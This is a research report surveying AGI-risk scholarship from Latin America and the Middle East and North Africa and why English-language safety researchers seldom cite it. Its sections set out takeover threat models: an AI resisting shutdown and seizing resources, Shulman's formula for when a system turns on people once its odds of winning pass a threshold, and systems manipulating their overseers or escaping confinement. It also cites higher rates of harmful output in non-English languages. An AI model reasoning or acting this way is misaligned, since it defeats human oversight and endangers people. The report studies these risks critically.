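# AGI risk scholarship outside the English-language safety community, and why it is rarely cited

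## What counts as AGI risk scholarship outside the safety community?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. For about twenty-five years, researchers have asked whether such systems could escape human control, and what would follow if they did. Most of these researchers work in the United States and the United Kingdom and write in English, and many belong to a network of laboratories, institutes, funders and web forums that this report calls the "safety community". Scholars in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia also write about AGI and its dangers, often in their own countries' university journals. The safety community appears to cite them rarely. Checking this requires first defining "outside the safety community" and "AGI", because people use both terms in several ways.

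### The terms and the argument

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed the range and proficiency of thought of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of test that people sit. OpenAI instead requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects these and other definitions, going back to one from 1997 that mentions industrial and military operations. It also notes press reports of a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to at least $100 billion in profits.

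Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and human extinction or catastrophe, and found that many define the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. This matters when comparing traditions, because a philosopher who argues that machines can never be conscious has not answered a worry about machines that are merely very competent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example in which people survive. It distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk, a wider category that includes the death of a significant fraction of humanity.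 Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the values it is meant to. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, refers to making AI act in accordance with "human values", a phrase that does not specify whose values.

The standard argument for existential risk from AI starts from the premise that developers will at some point build systems far more capable than people. Nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system exactly the aims its makers intend, so some systems will end up with aims that differ from ours. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so even a system with a harmless-sounding goal would do better by acquiring money, computing power or infrastructure, and by preventing anyone from switching it off. If it is much more capable than the people trying to stop it, they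 lose control and may not get it back. The argument does not depend on the system hating anyone or having feelings. The usual example, which the AI Now Institute retells in a summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Critics attack the standard argument at different points. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a 2015 paper that Jehn and colleagues summarise, accepts its logic but replies that its defenders confuse the possible with the likely. Others accept the conclusion but reach it differently. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions from AI build up until society cannot recover. Bareis and colleagues complain that the papers they read seldom discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. If they are right, an article from Nairobi or Bogotá about who owns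 the computers may be more relevant to AGI risk than it seems. The sensible rule is to count any work that argues about AGI, existential risk or alignment, including work that rejects the standard argument.

### The safety community

An article in Transformer traces alignment as a field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about twenty-five years ago. Stuart Russell later set up the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the research now happens inside AI companies, and much of the rest at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests advanced models. Newcomers train on programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Many of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good.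 The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's complaints about insularity harder to dismiss as those of an outsider.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions alongside research papers as ways ideas spread through this network. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. They took the ethics papers from two established conferences. For safety, which had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints (papers posted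 online before or without peer review).

Much AGI risk scholarship never becomes a paper. Jehn and colleagues point to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss technical work on AGI, and cite a 2022 survey that found only a small fraction of such research in ordinary academic channels. According to Transformer, people must win the trust of existing members to join the forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. The AI professor David Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

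Journals play a small part. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, analysed 608 publications from Scopus, a large commercial citation index. The two journals with the most articles were *Philosophical Studies*, with 12, and *AI and Society*, with 10. Some of the 608 publications also come from outside the safety community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found research on a wide range of risks unrelated to extinction. An engineer who studies faults in self-driving cars, for example, may regularly use the term "AI safety" without having heard of the Alignment Forum.

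Submitting an article on AGI to a refereed university journal is ordinary academic practice. The safety community has unusual publishing habits, and its members can easily miss work published in such journals.

### Outside by language, outside by network

An article in Portuguese or Arabic counts as outside the English-language safety community because of its language. Machine translation has made such an article easy to read, but a reader still has to know that it exists. Surveys of the literature could help, but Bareis and colleagues included only papers in English, and Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free citation index, for two English phrases.

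Scholars are outside the community by network when they share no co-authors, funders, teachers or forum contacts with it. This can be true even of scholars who write in English. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, although researchers in both fields write in the same language and often attend the same meetings.

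The figure probably overstates the social distance. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and people who write a paper together share its keywords, so the method itself tends to put co-authors in the same camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a different measure and still found a gap. In their collection, 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics, and 75 per cent of the ethics papers never refer to safety. Neither study covered the four regions, but both show that researchers can ignore a neighbouring literature in their own language, so language is unlikely to be the whole reason regional work goes uncited.

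A reference list can suggest that an author is outside the safety community's network, but someone has to check. Jehn and colleagues linked documents on catastrophic and existential risk that cited the same sources, a method known as bibliographic coupling. Roughly half of the 3,437 documents they began with did not connect to the main group. That half included work by insiders, such as a well-known report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and a book from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Some documents did not connect because their reference lists in OpenAlex were missing or faulty.

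### Four types of work

The clearest example of outside work is a local-language article in a regional journal, such as a Spanish-language essay on superintelligence in a Colombian university's philosophy review. Both language and network separate it from the safety community. Its likely readers are the author's colleagues and students, and citation counts from English-language papers don't measure whether they read it.

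Articles published in English in a regional journal or an institute's series avoid the language barrier but not the others. For example, Azmi and colleagues, three researchers at Malaysian universities, published their study of AI safety research in a Malaysian mathematics and informatics journal. Malaysia is just outside the four regions. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduced a set of commentaries for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The six contributors to the series wrote on Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. The series is regional in its subjects but only partly in its institutions, because its publisher is American. Much of it also concerns present harms, since Okolo holds that the dominant discussion gives too much room to "abstract future scenarios".

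Preprints by authors with no tie to the safety community appear on the same servers that safety researchers read every day. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by researchers and practitioners from Africa, may be one such preprint. It proposes, among other things, an African AI safety institute and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. A tie is hard to rule out, because it can be a fellowship, a small grant or a summer course, which title pages seldom list. The paper's subject is also borderline, because the risks it puts first are election deepfakes, dependence on foreign technology and lost jobs, and AGI is not among them.

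Another category is work from the region by people whom the safety community trained or funded. Okolo mentions several groups that could produce it: the ILINA Program, which runs fellowships for early-career safety researchers in Africa, AI Safety Cape Town, impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) seems to be an example. It argues that the path to highly capable, misaligned AI might run through a country in the global South, and it recommends persuading policymakers there to support measures against a global catastrophe. The paper applies the community's own argument to the global South, but we can't infer from the shared vocabulary that the community funded or trained the people who wrote it. The categories also overlap, since one contributor to the Brookings series, Grace Chege, was a junior research scholar at ILINA.

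Separating the four types is useful because each comparison isolates a different barrier to citation, whereas grouping them makes all the explanations look equally plausible. If language keeps safety researchers from citing regional work, English articles in Indian or Nigerian journals should be cited clearly more often than Spanish ones of similar quality. If the barrier is that nobody sees regional journals, preprints from the same countries should be cited more often than journal articles. If personal connections determine who gets cited, ILINA fellows should be cited more often than equally good authors without such contacts.

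### Research on a region's languages

Research on how AI models behave in languages other than English is distinct from scholarship produced where those languages are spoken, though the two are easily confused. The main survey of this research is *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), who reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. All the publications came from the major computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They found a large and growing gap in research attention between English and all other languages. Even languages with plenty of digital text received very little attention, and researchers rarely studied a non-English language by itself rather than as one of many in a multilingual test.

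The gap has practical consequences. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 207 studies and reports that harmful content generation rises from 1 per cent in English to 35 per cent in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

But Yong and colleagues counted the languages that papers study, not where their authors live or what they think. Their own affiliations are Brown University in the United States and Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian AI company. A later review of the same field, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), appeared at a conference in Rabat but comes entirely from institutions in Warsaw. An American test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Hausa would narrow the gap that Yong and colleagues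 measured, but a Nigerian philosopher's article in English on human extinction would not. Their review is good evidence that safety testing neglects most languages, but it is no evidence either way about whether Nigerian philosophers are neglected.

### Finding the work

The works discussed below came from open web searches and freely available texts. They are examples and can't show how common each kind of work is. Such searches favour articles with an English title or abstract, journals whose websites work, and authors who use the expected words. They miss printed journals, most theses and many books. They also miss scholars who discuss the loss of human control as a question of transhumanism, technological dependence or theology and never write "AGI". Groups with good websites and English newsletters turn up first, so work with ties to the safety community is probably over-represented.

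English-language searches turn up no census of AGI risk scholarship from the four regions. Azmi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no earlier study had quantified what Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America contribute to AI safety research. Their count by country covers only Scopus records containing the phrases "AI safety" or "safe AI", so it leaves out most of the literature at issue here. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their arrangements for AI safety, and one of its yes-or-no criteria is whether domestic institutions have published safety research since 2024. The assessors mainly check official websites, the preprint server arXiv and DBLP, an index of computer science, so a country could score a no even if its philosophers had published many articles on AGI in its university journals.

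## What do Latin American scholars argue about AGI?

Latin American scholars have written about AGI in philosophy, communication and management studies, and many of the examples below come from Brazil. Some accept the standard argument for existential risk and work on alignment. Others see AGI as a story that technology companies tell to gain power, and several take positions in between. They disagree about whether a machine built by people can end up pursuing something nobody wanted, and about whether it would have to be conscious to be dangerous.

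### Alignment research in Porto Alegre

Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira, philosophers at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS), accept almost all of the standard argument. In a Portuguese-language article for *Veritas*, their university's philosophy journal, Corrêa and Oliveira (2020) start from two of Nick Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the standard argument's point that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to protect and strengthen itself.

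Some Latin American scholars support the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's observation that facts about what is never logically yield a conclusion about what ought to be. A machine could know everything about human morality without caring about it. This shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but the size of the risk depends on how often training will produce bad ones, which the argument doesn't establish.

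The article also borrows a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman of when an AI system would turn on people. Let P be the probability that aggression succeeds, and let EU stand for the expected utility of an outcome, meaning how much the system values it. The system attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

Rearranging the formula shows that the system attacks once P, its chance of winning, is greater than (EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)) ÷ (EU(success) − EU(failure)). If success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 60, it attacks when its chance of winning passes 60 per cent. A system could therefore behave well for years and then stop because it had become more capable, with no change in its values. Making cooperation worth more to the system would raise the threshold, but the article doesn't pursue this remedy.

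Corrêa and Oliveira spend most of the article on how to give a machine human values, and they find fault with every method available in 2020. Hand-written rules fail because the world is too complex to write down, a point from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Training on labelled examples can teach the wrong lesson. They illustrate this with an old and possibly apocryphal story about a program trained to spot military vehicles among trees. All the photographs with vehicles were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognise bright pictures instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system works out what people want from what they do, but it may copy their mistakes and vices. A system that depends on human approval has an incentive to manipulate the people who give it.

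Corrêa and Oliveira suggest starting from a different theory of the mind. Situated embodied dynamics, a framework from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, treats brain, body and environment as a single changing system. Mathematically, the system is a set of possible states, an ordered set of times and a rule that turns each state into the next. No part of the system produces behaviour alone. They suspect that machines have failed to learn values partly because researchers ignored the body and the environment.

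This is the weakest step in the argument. The article describes no agent that learns a value in this way, and it doesn't explain why a machine with a body would be less inclined to seize resources. Animals have bodies and often fight over resources. The article offers the idea only as a possible approach and concedes that theoretical frameworks of this kind can be neither proved nor refuted.

### The pandemic as evidence

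*Singularity and Coordination Problems* (Oliveira and Corrêa, 2023) focuses on society more than on the machine itself. The article appeared in English in *Intelligere*, a journal of intellectual history at the University of São Paulo. It defines AGI as a system that exceeds human ability in any domain of interest, a higher standard than matching people across most tasks.

The paper repeats Bostrom's two theses and adds a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. For most possible reward functions, the best strategy in this model involves gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general, and so avoiding being switched off. The theorem describes agents that follow the best strategy, which real systems only approximate.

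In a model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. An AI system must first gain a decisive advantage over people, such as the ability to attack power grids and telecommunications faster than anyone can repair them. Attempts to confine and align it must also fail, and its goals must differ from ours. Oliveira and Corrêa cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software broke into systems in more than 99 countries, as a sign of what such an advantage might look like. They consider a sudden takeover much less realistic than a slow one, in which people come to depend on advanced AI and gradually fall under its control. Other writers describe a similar process as gradual disempowerment.

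Their evidence that AGI may be near is dated. They rely on expert surveys from the 2010s, and their most advanced example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They calculate that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme would cost about $80 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of US output. They also reproduce Baum's 2017 list of 45 projects to develop advanced AI. Thirteen were actively or moderately engaged with safety, two dismissed the need for it, and 30 gave no information.

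The most original part of the article compares a slow takeover to the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that both call for global coordination, which the world failed to achieve in 2020. It takes three failures from a 2020 essay by the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Governments did not learn from experience, although SARS, MERS and Ebola had all come within the previous two decades. They did not respond to warnings. Western countries had one to three months to prepare after China raised the alarm, and many had not even stocked enough masks. Governments were also slow to agree that there was a problem, with some leaders calling the disease "just a little flu". If governments neglect cheap precautions against a danger that epidemiologists fully recognise, they will probably do worse with one that experts still dispute.

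Oliveira and Corrêa rightly call this "weak evidence". It is a single case, and AI differs from a virus. Coordination should be easier for AI because only a few organisations can build the most advanced systems, whereas stopping a virus requires billions of people to change their behaviour. But AI developers expect to profit from going faster, which makes coordination harder, and almost nobody profits from spreading a virus.

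The conclusion is also too strong. The paper suggests that poor coordination may be "our only and true" existential risk. But even if every government agreed tomorrow to build only aligned systems, somebody would still have to know how to align one, and its authors' 2020 article maintains that nobody does. Coordination could give researchers more time to work this out, but their research would still be necessary.

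### Corrêa's conditions for alignment

In *Dynamic Normativity*, his English-language doctoral thesis at PUCRS, Corrêa (2024) returned to the technical problem. He worked with neural networks, which the *Veritas* article had described as unsuitable for learning values. He wanted to explain alignment without relying on any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

His explanation begins with how developers train a neural network. They choose a measure of error, called the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce it. Fitting a straight line to data has one best answer, which the algorithm can find. A neural network's loss has many low points, however, and networks with equally low loss can behave differently. Suppose every dog in the training pictures is white and every cat is black. A network that distinguishes dogs from cats gets the same score as one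 that distinguishes light from dark, and developers find out only afterwards which one they have.

Corrêa follows Evan Hubinger and colleagues in dividing the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained model pursues that objective, rather than another that happened to score well. The thesis concentrates on outer alignment.

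It sets out four necessary conditions. Alignment through learning is possible only if all of them hold:

1. Goals are a basic part of intelligent and intentional behaviour. We can therefore describe both people and machines by what they aim at.
2. Intentions run through human behaviour, so an observer can learn from people's actions what they are trying to do.
3. Preferences about how things ought to be run through human intentions. Someone who queues for a bus, for example, wants to catch it but also accepts a norm about taking turns.
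4. People leave their preferences in their surroundings by acting on them. A ramp beside a staircase records a judgement that wheelchair users should be able to get in.

Corrêa infers that a system with an accurate model of human intentions and surroundings could learn human norms without a programmer writing them down as rules. He calls three further conditions sufficient for a minimum level of alignment: the system must combine different people's preferences coherently and have a method for uncertain cases; its training objective must include human preferences; and it must have safeguards that limit harmful side effects. In his account, the better developers satisfy these conditions, the more aligned the system is. The later chapters apply the scheme to language models and compare ways of combining preferences, including majority voting and consensus.

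The four necessary conditions are plausible, but they establish only that a system could find out what people value. A con artist also has an accurate model of other people's intentions. The three "sufficient" conditions are meant to close this gap, but all three could hold while the model learns something other than its objective, as the network that sorts animals by colour does. They are therefore sufficient for a good objective at most, and an aligned system also needs inner alignment. The abstract is confusing too, because it says that any process that fails to meet both sets will fail, which makes all seven conditions necessary. The conditions are more defensible as a checklist of what alignment requires.

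The list does not include consciousness, which Corrêa treats as a possible feature of intelligence but not a requirement. He observes that companies and bee colonies act intelligently without, as far as we know, having experiences. Other Brazilian authors reject this view of intelligence.

### AGI as ideology

In *Inteligência Artificial Geral*, Furtado and Evangelista (2025) ask why AGI has come to seem inevitable and who benefits from that impression. They are communication scholars at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, and their paper appeared in *E-Compós*, the journal of Brazil's national association of graduate programmes in communication. Their main source is Álvaro Vieira Pinto, a Brazilian philosopher who wrote about the "cybernetic machines" of the 1960s and 1970s. They rank him among Brazil's greatest philosophers and say he is still little known there.

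Vieira Pinto's central concept is *técnica*, or technique, the way people use tools and methods to deal with nature and each other. He sees technique as part of human life, so it makes no sense to call a technology good, bad or neutral without asking what people use it for. He argues that enthusiasts and enemies of technology both make the mistake of detaching it from its makers and users and treating it as a thing with its own essence. He calls this *ideologização da técnica*, the turning of technique into ideology. It makes technology seem to drive history by itself and hides the interests of its owners.

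Furtado and Evangelista apply the idea to AGI. They describe one story in which AGI ends disease and scarcity and another in which it causes extinction. Both present AGI as an independent force, and both suit the companies that build it, because even the frightening story implies that these companies need more power to keep the machines under control. Meanwhile, the public hears less about how much energy it takes to train large models, or about the thousands of Brazilians who label data and moderate content for an average of less than 600 reais a month. Following Vieira Pinto, Furtado and Evangelista want dominated societies to develop their own technologies to solve their own problems rather than reject technology.

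They also use Vieira Pinto to argue that AGI is impossible. He defines thinking as forming projects to resolve a contradiction with nature or society. In his view, a machine has no such contradictions. The problems it solves belong to people, and it cannot recognise its own output as a solution. He also argues that creative thought follows no fixed rule, since a rule for inventing things would leave nothing new to invent. A machine, however, works only as its developer programmed it to. He concludes that machines imitate thought, although he allows that they may do so efficiently.

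Vieira Pinto's account of tools also counts against the word "general". He argues that a tool is always for some kind of work, so a universal tool is a contradiction in terms. Furtado and Evangelista conclude that AI will never dominate humanity, but will always serve the interests of the particular people who created it.

This conclusion does not follow from the argument about thinking, because the standard argument for AGI risk requires only that a machine be competent. Vieira Pinto's concession about imitation is enough to meet that requirement, since a machine that imitates planning well enough to obtain money and computing power is competent whether or not it has contradictions to resolve.

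The main dispute is over whether machines stay within their makers' purposes. It was reasonable to claim that they did in the 1970s, when programmers wrote out what a machine should do. Developers now train a network and then find out what it has learned. In Corrêa's example of the dogs and cats, the network sorts the animals by colour, which serves no one's purpose. Furtado and Evangelista could reply that people still choose to release such a system and usually profit from it. That is true, and it matters for deciding whom to blame, but people can release a system and profit from it without being able to control it.

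The argument about universal tools has a similar weakness. AGI as most people define it covers most intellectual tasks, not every imaginable task. Vieira Pinto accepts that a tool may have a range of uses, as long as they form a connected class. An ordinary computer plays chess, keeps accounts and edits photographs. If these uses form a connected class, the intellectual tasks of an AGI may form one too. If they don't, the computer is a counterexample to his rule.

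Furtado and Evangelista make a related but better argument about testing, which they take from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the pursuit of AGI. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it should do and under what conditions. A system for any task in any circumstances has no complete specification, so no set of tests could show that it is safe. Corrêa likewise says that nobody can fully understand a large network's behaviour before releasing it or testing it exhaustively. The testing argument is a good reason to fear AGI as well as not to build it, and it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that AI will always obey its creators.

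These objections don't refute the charge of ideology, because it doesn't depend on whether machines can think. A company may profit from a true warning, so exposing the motive doesn't show that the warning is false, but it does give readers a reason to check what the company wants in return. Furtado and Evangelista say that the race to build AGI helps companies evade legal and fiscal responsibilities. Evidence could settle this claim, but they name no law that a government weakened because of the race.

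Their article cites nothing by Corrêa, although they shared his language and country and he had been publishing on alignment in Brazil for five years. Corrêa and the article both received Brazilian public funding, he through a federal scholarship and the article through the state research foundation of Rio de Janeiro.

### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Corrêa leaves out consciousness, and Furtado and Evangelista deny that machines can think at all. Ricardo Andrade instead argues, in *Problemas filosóficos de la inteligencia artificial general* (2023), that a machine becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable of consciousness. Andrade works at the National University of Río Negro in Argentina, but the journal is based in Seville, so the paper counts as Latin American scholarship only because of its author.

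Andrade coins the term "necroware" for a superintelligence that directs its self-improvement towards war and tries to begin a new era through violence. He describes several ways it could arise. Humans might deny rights to a conscious machine, or the two might fail to understand each other. The machine might suffer an "ontological crisis" on discovering that the concepts it inherited from people do not fit the world. States, companies or terrorists might also create necroware deliberately.

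To lower the risk, he draws on the relational ethics of the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. On this view, a being's moral status comes from how others meet and treat it, not from properties such as sentience that we would first have to detect. People and machines should therefore learn about each other through dialogue and develop shared ideas of law and compassion, supported by safety protocols. In the last part of the article, he extends this into space and imagines an "Exocene", an era in which machines, cyborgs and other forms of life inhabit distant planets.

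Much of Andrade's argument attributes a human psychology to machines. He treats chatbot "hallucinations" as an early form of disturbed perception that might one day lead to mass killing, but the word is only a label for false or senseless output. He also criticises catastrophe stories for projecting human behaviour onto machines, but later accepts anthropomorphism as a basis for his own ethics. Dialogue with a hostile system wouldn't necessarily help, since the system could use it to deceive. The suggestion that mistreating machines might provoke conflict is more promising. It is consistent with Shulman's formula, in which a system that gains little from cooperation has less to lose by attacking. Andrade grants that AGI did not look imminent when he wrote, and defends his speculation as preparation.

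In *General artificial intelligence* (2024), Luís Estevinha Rodrigues doubts that philosophy can settle whether machines will ever equal or surpass humans in intelligence, consciousness, understanding and creativity. He calls the moment when they do the "singularity", and already uses "AGI" for present-day neural networks. Rodrigues teaches at the Federal University of Ceará in north-eastern Brazil, and the article is in Portuguese despite its English title.

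Rodrigues compares the debate with a scene in *The Lusiads*, the sixteenth-century Portuguese epic by Luís de Camões, in which an old man on the shore at Restelo foretells disaster as the explorers set sail. In his comparison, sceptical philosophers are the old man and technology executives are the explorers, though some executives play both parts by warning the public about AI while their companies continue to build it. Rodrigues regards many of these warnings as hypocritical publicity, a view close to that of Furtado and Evangelista.

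Rodrigues mainly argues that the cases for and against the singularity cancel each other out. He sorts the arguments for it into three families: that machines will emulate the brain, that machine learning will lead to consciousness, and that thought can exist in any suitable material. He sorts the objections into three as well: that machines lack real creativity and causal thought, that they handle symbols without understanding them, and that they differ too much from minds in their nature. He then sets David Chalmers's claim that any system with the right functional organisation will be conscious, whether it consists of neurons or silicon, against Noam Chomsky's claim that programs such as ChatGPT cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Rodrigues finds both plausible and concludes that neither side has won the debate.

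But Chalmers and Chomsky can both be right. Chalmers states a general principle about minds, while Chomsky criticised the chatbots of 2023. A better program would refute Chomsky's criticism, but neither a better program nor a poor one would refute Chalmers's principle. Two arguments cancel out only if they address the same question and have about equal weight, and Rodrigues doesn't weigh these two. He acknowledges that a few examples can't prove his point. Even if the arguments balanced perfectly, the singularity would remain a serious possibility, and people usually take precautions against those.

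His positive proposal is more useful. He expects a "weak-strong" AGI, which stays weak in consciousness while its capabilities keep growing. He presents this as a moderate forecast between two extremes. However, the standard argument is about exactly this kind of machine, so the future he forecasts is no safer.

*La Singularidad en Inteligencia Artificial* (Asplanato, 2026), a Spanish-language paper for CILAC, a science forum for Latin America and the Caribbean, also separates ability from consciousness. Roberto Asplanato distinguishes two kinds of singularity. The functional kind is rapid growth in AI's abilities, which he says is already happening. The strong ontological kind would occur if a machine became a person, or if a human being became in essence an artefact, for example by uploading a mind to a computer.

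Asplanato argues that whether a machine could become a person depends on the philosophy one starts from. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so their answer is yes in principle. Supporters of integrated information theory say that a machine would be conscious if it integrated enough information. Followers of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas say no, because an artefact is organised from outside, whereas a living being is organised by its own inner principle. Asplanato gives the main objection to each view and concludes that more data will not decide between them. He says governments can act without an answer, and shows that UNESCO, the European Union, Pope Leo XIV and secular critics of technology companies name many of the same dangers despite their different philosophies.

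Asplanato first defines the singularity as growth that becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. He then divides it into a functional kind, which includes growing ability, and an ontological kind, which includes personhood. This distinction keeps a metaphysical dispute from delaying policy, but neither kind includes loss of control. The scheme therefore omits an important case, a machine that escapes human control without ever being a person.

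### What companies and governments should do

If the danger comes from capable systems rather than conscious ones, the organisations that build and use them matter more. In *Administración, inteligencia artificial y riesgo existencial*, Pineda-Henao and Londoño-Cardozo say that existential risk researchers and management researchers have ignored each other's subjects. Both trained at the National University of Colombia and write in Spanish.

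They argue that conventional management values profit, efficiency and productivity above human dignity and the environment, so organisations managed this way are liable to build and use AI dangerously. As a remedy, they propose drawing on schools of thought that already criticise conventional management: critical management studies, critical organisation studies and radical humanistic management. Scholars in these fields could influence public policy, change what business students learn and set up research on preventing existential risks.

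They adopt Bostrom's four types of existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out, stagnates permanently before its technology matures, reaches technological maturity but uses it badly, or flourishes for a while and then ruins its prospects. They also present critics of Bostrom, including David Manheim, who argues that complex systems are fragile and can fail without any single dangerous technology. Manheim's view suits a theory about organisations particularly well because, like the "accumulative" risk that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes, it focuses on many ordinary failures and the institutions that allow them.

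The chapter correctly explains "maxipok", Bostrom's term for the rule that we should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, one without an existential catastrophe. But it then makes a conspicuous mistake by attributing the idea to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, citing a 1914 work in which he supposedly called man a "maxipok being". The main argument doesn't rely on this attribution, but it is incomplete. A company whose managers have studied radical humanism still has to compete with companies whose managers have not, so better education may change little unless the law also restrains those rivals.

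Asplanato addresses governments with a seven-part agenda for Latin America. Within three to five years, he wants them to create regional computing centres and language models trained on Latin American data. Within one or two years, they would adapt rules such as the European Union's AI Act to their countries' capacities, set up independent supervisors, and require explanations and a right of appeal when an algorithm helps to decide on credit, jobs, public services or justice. They would extend social security to data labellers immediately. He also wants public education about AI and forums where citizens, companies and researchers can discuss it.

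These measures deal with dependence, unfair decisions and bad working conditions, and most would be worthwhile even if AGI never arrived. None of those listed here would test whether an advanced system resists control or prepare a government for one that does. Asplanato leaves superintelligence to long-range forecasting rather than immediate policy. Yet his timeline, which he calls illustrative, predicts AI that can redesign its own algorithms between 2030 and 2035. Under his plan, the regional computing centres would open between 2029 and 2031, so a government might finish building them just as such systems became available to run there.

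## What do scholars in the Middle East and North Africa argue about AGI?

Scholars in Iran, Turkey, Iraq and Tunisia have written about AGI in journals of philosophy, theology, media studies, folklore and political science. Most of those discussed here think advanced AI could endanger humanity. They disagree about whether the danger would come from the AI itself, from the people who own it or from a slow change in human culture.

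Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, a claim he rejected. Other writers use it as a synonym for AGI, which requires ability but not a mind.

### Forecasts of the singularity

Çağatay (2019) argues in *Yapay Zekâ ve Tekillik* ("Artificial Intelligence and Singularity") that the singularity could realistically arrive within two to three decades. He teaches philosophy at the Social Sciences University of Ankara and published the article in *MetaZihin*, a Turkish journal of AI and the philosophy of mind. He defines the singularity as the point at which science and technology advance too fast for today's people, tools and institutions to follow. This definition leaves open whether the result would be good or bad. It also allows for preparation,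 because better institutions, or people with enhanced minds, might keep up with changes that nobody could follow now.

Çağatay argues that AGI would bring about the singularity through "science machines", AI systems that can do research. Training a human scientist takes decades, but a science machine can be copied like any other software. With enough copies, research would speed up, including research on better science machines. He points out that the machines only have to imitate human thought well enough to produce knowledge, even if they don't think in Searle's sense.

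His date comes from an estimate by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who wrote in 2006 that simulating a human brain would take about a million times more computing power than existing machines had. A million is roughly twenty doublings, which would take forty years at one doubling every two years, ending in 2046. To show how badly intuition handles this kind of growth, he imagines a spacecraft travelling at 500,000 kilometres an hour. If engineers add 100,000 each year, it needs 9,995 years to reach the speed of light, about a billion kilometres an hour. If they instead increase its speed by 10% each year, he says it needs only 153 years. The correct figure is about 80, which supports his point more strongly.

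The forecast is weaker than the example. Çağatay concedes that computing power may stop doubling because manufacturers cannot shrink conventional transistors much further. Even with enough power to simulate a brain, researchers would still need to work out how to write the program. But AGI may not require a simulated brain, as he notes, and a more efficient program could arrive earlier on weaker hardware. Since AGI could come later or earlier for these reasons, 2046 is more an illustration than an estimate.

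He worries mainly about the growing power of individuals. In the Middle Ages, it would have taken millions of people to destroy a city of 100,000 within hours, and with a nuclear weapon it takes far fewer. Without regulation, he expects the singularity to give individuals powers well beyond a home-made bomb. He adds that the process may be impossible to stop once it begins, so humanity could not learn by trial and error as it usually does. But he expects the science machines to be hard-working, careful and unprejudiced because they lack emotional needs. He does not discuss whether they might pursue aims that nobody gave them.

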